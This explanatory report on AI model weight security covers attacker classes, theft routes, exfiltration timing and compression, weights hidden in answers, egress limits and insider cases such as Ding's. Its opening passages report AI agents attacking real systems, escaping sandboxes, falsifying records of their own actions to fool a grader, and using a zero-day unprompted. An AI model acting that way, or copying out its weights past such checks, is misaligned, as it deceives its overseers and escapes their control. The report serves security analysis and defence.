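Every large organisation has some wrong settings, and most do little harm because nobody tries them. An agent is likely to try them sooner or later if it works for 34 hours, as one of Anthropic's did, and a company runs it many thousands of times. Anthropic's July review found attacks on real systems in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 from these runs would have had about a 96 per cent chance of missing all six attacks.

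More capable models need not cause more incidents, because incidents also depend on what a model is willing to do. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer rate is much lower, but still far too high to rely on the models' restraint if the sandbox fails. Configuration errors explain how most of the incidents started, but not why OpenAI's agents kept finding new ways out after each repair. On that point, the evidence favours the view that the agents' growing abilities were to blame.

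In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the July attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI has since had another warning, the September escape. The July agents were easy to notice because they crashed a server and left tens of thousands of messages. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These were attempts to fool the automatic grader, not people. An agent that used the same skill to hide from its developer would be much harder to notice.

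## Who could steal a model, and by what routes?

A human thief faces the same obstacles as an AI agent trying to copy out its own weights, and the thief's chances depend on money, skill and time. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 routes to the weights and estimates how feasible each route is for each class. Later assessments use a similar scale. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 on security reviews that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five.

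### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation rather than an organisation, so an attack by a capable hacking group counts as OC2 if it is only opportunistic.

| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
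| OC2 | One broadly capable person with their own hacking tools | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
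| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The budgets cover only the operation itself, so they understate the resources states have. An intelligence service already has tools, stolen passwords and knowledge of unreported software flaws from earlier work, which it can reuse at little cost. It can also intercept communications, and its staff don't have to fear prosecution at home. RAND estimated that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

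RAND's OC3 category groups insiders with criminal groups because defending against either takes about the same investment. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal group, but may already have access to the weights. The defensive measures only partly overlap, so a company could be well protected against one threat and badly against the other.

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading states. RAND was more cautious about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, it thought nobody could yet build one. Each level describes a result, and RAND suggested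 measures for reaching it but did not intend them as a formal standard.

### Nine kinds of route

RAND grouped the 38 routes into nine categories. It found real examples of the vast majority of these routes, though mostly in attacks on targets other than AI developers.

An attacker can run unauthorised code on a company's machines by exploiting flaws in its software. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Attackers can also use other people's passwords and keys. According to Harjas's essay *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026), the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts.

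A more ambitious attacker goes after the system that decides whose passwords and keys are valid. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. They made false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Looking for a wrong setting or a forgotten copy is often easier than confronting the main security system. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, many times the size of a frontier model, because an access token covered more files than intended. The data included passwords and keys.

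Some routes are specific to AI developers. Attackers can exploit flaws in the software that trains and runs models, or try to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers. They have exploited flaws in Ray, a tool that many leading AI companies use, to tamper with models, read sensitive data and steal computing time. Attackers can also compromise a supplier, as happened with Mercor. The hackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

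Cutting a network off from the internet doesn't fully protect it. One category of attack covers ways to reach isolated networks, tap wires or pick up the sounds and radio signals that equipment gives off. The CIA once listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy. An expert told RAND that classified networks, which should have no contact with the internet, accidentally came into contact with it about 300 times a year.

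Physical access covers seven routes, from planting a USB stick to seizing a building with soldiers. Thieves posing as night cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank installed devices that recorded keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The last category, human intelligence, means getting people to help through money, threats, persuasion or deception. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

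A developer has to guard all nine, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, fully updated software would not have stopped Montes.

### How RAND scored the routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to its report's conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six in national security and six in the wider security industry. The others were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, reviewed draft scores over several rounds, and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND discarded opinions that known attacks contradicted.

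A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The assumed victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection. These are some of the scores:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
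| Finding and exploiting single zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct access to many zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong settings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with outside code the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
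| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Against such a company, OC3 attackers score 4 or 5 on 13 of the 38 routes, and a top-priority state operation (OC5) scores 5 on 20. Even OC5 scores only 3 on exploiting wrong settings, presumably because no amount of money helps if the company has not made the mistake.

The RAND report by Nevo and colleagues is inconsistent about how many routes only states can use. Its summary says that about a dozen are probably infeasible for non-state attackers, but chapter 5 gives the number as eight. By that chapter's own rule (a score of 1 for OC1 to OC3, and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5), the full table contains nine, or eight without military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. "Infeasible" is also too strong, since a score of 1 allows for a success rate of up to one in five.

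The scores count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, but a real theft usually takes several such steps, so the scores do not measure the chance that somebody will steal a particular model. If a thief needs three steps and each has a 60 per cent chance of success, he completes all three only about 22 per cent of the time. He may have several routes at each step, which improves his odds, but a frontier developer should be better protected than an average company.

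Each score also combines what attackers can do with what they are willing to do. RAND thought that an army could seize a data centre without much difficulty, but gave this route a low score because of the enormous cost and the likely retaliation. A government in a serious crisis might accept both, which would suddenly make the score too low. The estimates for state attackers assume a foreign service working in secret, so they understate the danger to a company whose own government is willing to use force against it.

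Many of RAND's national security experts said that most of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason to ask experts rather than count known attacks, but it also means outsiders cannot check their claims and the other experts were partly guessing.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Each score is for one operation against one target, but a developer may face many operations. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, which is within RAND's lowest band, and does not affect the others, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). A leading state could make 100 attempts in a year, and with a 2 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent.

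In practice, attempts on the same company are unlikely to be independent, because they meet the same defences. Suppose one company in five has a weakness that attackers exploit in half of their attempts, and the other four have none. The average chance of success per attempt is still 10 per cent. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts on a randomly chosen company succeeds is now only about 20 per cent, because every attempt fails at four companies in five.

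Attempts also affect one another. After a failed attempt, the company may notice and close the gap, or the attacker may learn what to try next. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, describes AI agents that got into a system after a day of failed attempts. The 65 per cent figure is best read as a warning that a small risk per attempt can add up, not as a forecast.

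### What the experts disagreed about

RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about what states can do. Some thought the measures RAND suggests for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's scores for states fall somewhere between these two views, which have very different implications for how much a developer should spend on security.

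Experts also disagree about side-channel attacks, which infer data from a machine's sounds, power use or radio signals. Many consider it infeasible to steal a whole model this way, because the signals carry too little data for such a large file. But a key that decrypts the weights is tiny, and researchers have extracted keys from outside a room with about $3,000 of equipment. The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone would need the technique when easier routes are open than about whether it works.

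The experts also disagreed about direct access to many zero-days. States can obtain zero-days in ways that others cannot. China, for example, requires people who discover flaws to report them to the state before telling the software's maker. RAND argued that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different kind of threat from one with two, because the attacker with 50 can defeat several layers of defence and the monitoring software.

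Experts increasingly agreed that insiders are a major risk and deserve a major effort. A later group, at the 2025 workshop for RAND's study of algorithmic insights, shared this concern. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, participants consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as the most important threat to know-how.

### What AI has changed since 2024

RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly: tricking staff, cracking passwords and all five routes specific to AI. It marked none of the four routes that exploit software flaws, but AI has since had some of its clearest effects on them.

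In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a zero-day and used it without being told to. Attackers now use agents to find and exploit zero-days. In November, after a day of failures, suspected China-linked hackers used agents to find an unknown flaw in medical-imaging software and gain full control of a university server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Cairn, the software directing the agents, is open source, so other attackers can use it. The case is weaker evidence of what amateurs could do, because the suspected attackers may have had a state's support.

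The cost of turning a flaw into a working attack has also fallen. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and produced 948 working exploits in a 30-hour run that cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per exploit. RAND assumed that an OC3 operation, which has a slightly smaller budget than that run, would need ten professionals and several months. The exploits only give full control of a machine to someone who already has limited access to it, so a thief would still need another way in. A criminal group also lacks OpenAI's models and engineers.

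Companies also have less time to install fixes. A fix shows an attacker what was wrong with the old version, and Google has found an AI tool that generates exploits from fixes, according to Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026). Google's researchers have also seen state-backed and criminal groups adopt systems of cooperating AI agents, according to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026). A separate analysis by Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. The flaws that AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, according to Kovacs's *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026).

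Attackers can do some of this without access to the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. The institute cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Lawfare, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have concluded that AI's hacking abilities can no longer be kept out of the wrong hands.

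The evidence that AI turns beginners into capable hackers is weaker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which, among participants who completed a hacking challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technically trained participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The models also refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI, which slowed some of them down. A criminal could avoid these refusals by using an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

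If RAND's experts scored the routes again today, they would probably raise the scores of OC1 and OC2 for finding zero-days. They might also raise OC3's score for having many zero-days at once, which was only 2. A later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allows a partial comparison. In 2024 the experts gave amateurs (OC1) a score of 1 for tampering with outside code, while the later study's experts considered such attacks feasible even for OC1. But the later study was about stealing know-how and collected its ratings differently, and it attributes the high scores to the openness of the software supply chain, not to AI.

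AI also blurs the classes, because RAND classifies an operation by what it is comparable to. One person directing a team of agents may achieve as much as ten professionals, and would then belong in OC3 despite having spent only $10,000. The definition of SL2 would stay the same, but a system at SL2 would stop fewer of its potential attackers. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that as each attack gets cheaper, attackers can try more targets and cover more of a large company's systems. Irregular is not a neutral source, because it sells security services to AI developers and one of its founders co-wrote the 2024 study, but its argument fits the falling cost of exploits.

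Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and a frontier developer gets access to the best ones before most attackers do. That helps only if the developer installs fixes quickly, including fixes for software it buys from others.

AI has probably done less to close the gap between criminals and states. Nine of the routes in RAND's table are effectively open only to states. Four of these require physical access, and two depend on getting an agent hired or gaining financial or legal influence over the company. Better hacking could help with some of them, for example by disabling cameras and digital locks, but a language model cannot give a criminal group soldiers or diplomatic protection. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that no company can defend itself alone against attackers who have both.

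## How quickly could a model be copied out?

A thief who has reached the weights still has to get them out of the building. A password or a chat log leaves in a moment, but a frontier model takes up terabytes, and sending terabytes over a network takes time and leaves traces in the traffic records. The longer the transfer takes, the better the developer's chance of noticing it and cutting the connection. A simple formula gives the time:

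time = size of the weights / (compression factor × usable outgoing rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The usable rate is the share of the outgoing connection the thief can use without setting off an alarm.

A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it at 1 megabyte per second takes about 23 days. If the thief first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size, sending it takes about 35 hours, and if he compresses it to a hundredth, under 6 hours.

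Some models are already compressed on the developer's own servers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes, but Willison (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* explains that Moonshot supplies the weights in a format that uses about four bits for each. Compressing Kimi K3 to one bit per weight would therefore make the file only about 4.5 times smaller, not 16 times. Bits per weight are a better guide to file size than compression factors, which depend on the starting point.

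### Compression that suits a thief

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so the compressed version has to work quickly every time the model produces a word, which limits how much they can compress it. According to *All for 1-Bit* (2026), methods that nominally use one bit per weight often need two to four in practice. A thief can compress the model more because he unpacks the file only once, on his own machines. He can spend days unpacking it and then repair the damage from compression with further training.

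Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this freedom helps. Their method splits the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. It then does the same to the remaining error, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model on ordinary text. They tested this on two of Alibaba's open-weight models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

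| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The repair took little training. For the smaller model, it used a billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.01 per cent of the text in the model's original training. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the model's abilities must have survived in the compressed file.

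The paper's claim of 16-fold compression with little loss depends on the smaller model, which lost 1.6 points when compressed 14-fold. The larger model lost 22 points when compressed 11-fold, but it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model had, and might have recovered further with more. At the larger model's mildest compression, a standard method for ordinary operators did just as well as the thief's method, which was clearly better only at the most extreme setting.

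The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed a third model, Llama-3-70B, 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They found that the unpacked weights were still close to the originals, but lacked the resources to test whether the model still worked. The 6-hour figure is therefore a guess. The 35-hour figure has some experimental support, though from a model hundreds of times smaller than the one in the example. MMLU also consists of short questions, whereas a thief who wanted an agent for long hacking tasks might find that small errors added up over hundreds of steps.

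### What a busy service has to send

The developer can lower the other part of the formula, the outgoing rate, with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes can get out, nobody can steal more than that, however they broke in. The limit works even if nobody notices the attack. Anthropic had put preliminary limits in place by May 2025, and wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it expected them eventually to make theft very difficult even for an attacker who had compromised much of its systems.

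But a public service has to send answers to its users. Brown and colleagues assumed a service with 100 million users a day, each of whom receives ten pages of text. At 500 words a page and six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes per user and 3 terabytes a day, or one and a half times the size of the 2-terabyte model. The average rate would be 35 megabytes per second. A cap that allowed this much traffic would be far too high to protect the weights.

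The developer can use compression too. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 blog post, proposes keeping the valuable model in an inner data centre and placing copies of a weaker model, whose loss the company could tolerate, both inside and outside. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, so only the information needed to correct its predictions has to leave the inner data centre. The outside copy uses this information to rebuild the full text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used this method to compress chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. Redwood hoped to reach as little as 0.1 bits per token, but its own small experiment only reached somewhat below one bit.

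The next table applies these figures to the same busy service, assuming 70,000 words are about 100,000 tokens. The times are for a thief who takes over the whole connection.

| How the answers leave | Output per day | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send the same model compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As plain text | 3 terabytes | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| Compressed to a tenth | 300 gigabytes | 7 days | 10 hours |
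| At 0.1 bits per token | 9 gigabytes | 7 months | 14 days |

Only the last row gives the developer much time, and nobody has shown that a real service can achieve it. Sending out pictures, sound and video would shorten the time, because a single image can take up fifty times as much data as a user's ten pages of text. Brown and colleagues suggest producing such media on separate machines, so that the servers with the weights send out only text.

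The Redwood post is more hopeful, because it considers how much a model writes over its whole lifetime. If a company expected its best model to write vastly more text than it had parameters, it would probably do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Before compression, the best model's total output might therefore be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights. Cheaper models write far more text for their size, so limits protect them less. The post, which was not written by a security expert, puts the chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building at about 25 per cent, and the chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence at about 60 per cent.

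A more radical idea is to let the strongest model answer only yes or no. In an experiment by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, a small model attempted a problem, asked a large model ten yes-or-no questions, and revised its answer. Only ten bits had to leave the large model's server. On easier tests, this fixed 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had got right, but on harder tests it fixed only 7 to 38 per cent. Much of the gain on the easier tests came from the process of checking, since the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions. The method is untested on open-ended work such as writing or giving advice.

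A developer that uses a model only internally can set much tighter limits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, proposes a network with no internet connection and a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices under guard. The cap may prevent companies from training one model across several sites, which could be a major drawback. The draft also assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the network, and calls for other protections where they are not.

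### Weights hidden in answers

Brown and colleagues consider a thief who controls the servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accounts he has set up. This avoids filling the whole connection, which would interrupt the service and give him away. In text, he might hide data by choosing between words that fit equally well. They assume he has up to 200,000 accounts and that a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data.

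If the accounts receive only text, the thief gets 600 megabytes a day. Copying a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the size assumed for GPT-4, would take over 16 years, or about six months if the thief compressed it by a factor of 32. If each account also received one image a day, the times would fall to about four months without compression and about four days with it.

The thief's chance of finishing is (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of detection each day and *T* is the number of days. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1 per cent, which gives the six-month theft an 83 per cent chance of success. If *p* were 1 per cent, the chance would be 15 per cent. The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows, and the calculation leaves out the extra risk of detection when a thief sends more data or runs the compression on the victim's machines.

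Developers can also check the answers for hidden data. A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a separate, isolated server to run the model again with the same seed and flag tokens that it would have been unlikely to pick. Chips differ slightly in their arithmetic, so a thief could still hide some data, but this was less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic in tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

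A model that takes 200 days to copy out might be out of date by the end. But if the thief could compress it by a factor of 16, copying it would take about 13 days. Checking also doesn't help if the theft is over before anyone responds, for example because 10,000 compromised servers each send out a small piece at once.

### What a limit misses

An egress limit restricts only the connections it covers, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage device. To address that, the Redwood post proposes a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups of five and watch one another. The limit also doesn't protect a backup in a building without a cap, or prevent unauthorised access that leaves the weights in place. Algorithmic insights are small enough to be sent out under almost any cap.

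### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the model. The first makes the weights harder to compress. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for patterns that repeat across its weights made compression 3 to 10 per cent less effective. This would add only one to four hours to the 35-hour transfer in the earlier example, so the defence is hardly worth using.

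The second defence is to keep changing the weights while the model's answers stay the same, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. This is possible because some weights matter only in combination. In the part of the network that controls attention to earlier words, the result depends on the product *Q*ᵀ*K* of two tables of weights. The developer can replace *K* with *OK* and *Q* with (*O*⁻¹)ᵀ*Q*, where *O* is any invertible matrix, without changing the product. But a thief can also use the product to align the stolen pieces, by applying a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, to each stolen version.

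The researchers easily recovered one layer of a model in this way, but relearning all the layers at once was much harder. They also tried adding noise, which disrupted the attacker's calculation but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 per cent, and they expected a skilled attacker to filter it out. They concluded that changing the weights is not enough on its own. It would still make a slow theft take more work.

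The third defence is a forensic watermark, which, like the mark in Mistral's miqu, helps only after a theft. The developer makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights that together encode the time and the server. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. Brown and colleagues consider this the most attractive of the three defences because it adds so little overhead. Each server's copy can carry a different mark, so the mark can show which server a stolen copy came from, even if the thief used a portable drive.

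However, their test was gentle. They did not deliberately try to remove the mark, and the thief in their compression experiment retrained the model on up to a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as this test used. The developer also needs access to the stolen weights to read the mark, so it would be little help against a spy who keeps them secret.

### Weights in the memory of rented machines

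Developers often run their models in other companies' data centres, where someone might read the weights straight from a chip's memory or tap the link between a chip and its host computer. Normal software makes this easier by storing the weights in large, unbroken blocks in a predictable order. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a program that loads a model's layers in random order, spreads each one across the memory and can reshuffle them while the model runs. The program also fills the link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying the weights through it.

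In the researchers' tests, the extra traffic raised the time needed to extract 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. They could reassemble 11 gigabytes of a model from raw memory in about eight hours without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes in that time with it. The model answered as quickly as before, but took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte to load, and each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. Performance stayed stable if the reshuffles were at least 1,500 processing steps apart.

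Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They tested CloakLM against adaptations of two known attacks, and accept that determined attackers may find ways around it. It also depends on the security of the computer that runs the model, because that computer has the map of where everything is. CloakLM could therefore hinder a dishonest data-centre technician or a neighbouring customer, but not the thief Brown and colleagues describe, who already controls the server.

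## What can insiders take?

Egress limits and reshuffled weights hinder a thief who has to move a very large file. An insider, meaning an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access, may not need to move one. For example, an engineer whose job requires her to read a design document can remember the parts that matter.

Insiders are hard to stop because their thefts can look like ordinary work. The thief uses his own password to open files he already uses for his job. He often knows what the security team watches, and his colleagues trust him. For RAND's study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts which routes each class of attacker could use. The experts rated approaching staff, and exploiting weaknesses in how a company manages its people and procedures, as highly feasible for every class, even amateurs.

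### Money, pressure and conviction

Many insiders take files when they change jobs. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, stole trade secrets around the time Uber recruited him. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (Fortune, 2020), but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

A state can recruit someone who already has access. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years* describes a sailor, Jinchao Wei, who sold defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000. An AI researcher earns far more than a sailor and would probably cost more to bribe, but operations in RAND's OC4 category have budgets of up to $10 million. A state can also threaten a researcher's relatives, or send its own agent to apply for a job. North Korea has placed remote workers in American technology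 companies under false names, mostly to earn wages, and a spy could use the same access.

Other insiders act out of conviction. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets because he was a communist, and A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan largely out of patriotism. A researcher who believes that no company should control advanced AI might publish the weights, and a pay rise would not dissuade her.

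Carelessness is probably more common than any of these. People describe their work at conferences, at parties and in job interviews. Others are merely curious, reportedly including the group that gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor.

### The Google engineer

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. His job entitled him to read confidential documents about the data centres' chips and control systems. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied the text into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

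Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in total, that the former Google engineer, Ding, had taken. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. Those documents described Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The charges did not involve the weights of any model.

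About three weeks after the uploads began, a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. He later spent five months in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for AI data centres. He did not tell Google about either company. In one document, Zhisuan mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

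Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files during another trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy, but he did not mention the thousand or more files he had uploaded earlier. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

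Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, searched his network activity logs and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

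More than 19 months had passed since the first upload, even though Google's own records contained the evidence. Ding was not especially careful. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that other cases had similar features, "but not quite as blatantly", because Ding had advertised Google's technology to investors. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more disciplined insider with no company to promote might never have been noticed.

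### Theft or espionage?

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised the trade secret counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Stealing one for anybody's commercial benefit can bring up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, and prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

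Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that some carried no confidentiality notice. The lawyers added that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecution experts replied that the files would let him skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Still, the defence's argument suggests that a company may find it harder to prove that information was secret if it let all its employees read it.

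In August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and kept the seven for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to officials. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The thefts for which the jury convicted him had taken place months earlier.

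On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that the sentence also includes two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, although Business Today (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction. Sentences vary considerably between cases. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, transferred more than 3,600 files from a Californian company, pleaded guilty to one count of theft and received 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. The files concerned technology for detecting missiles, which may explain much of the difference.

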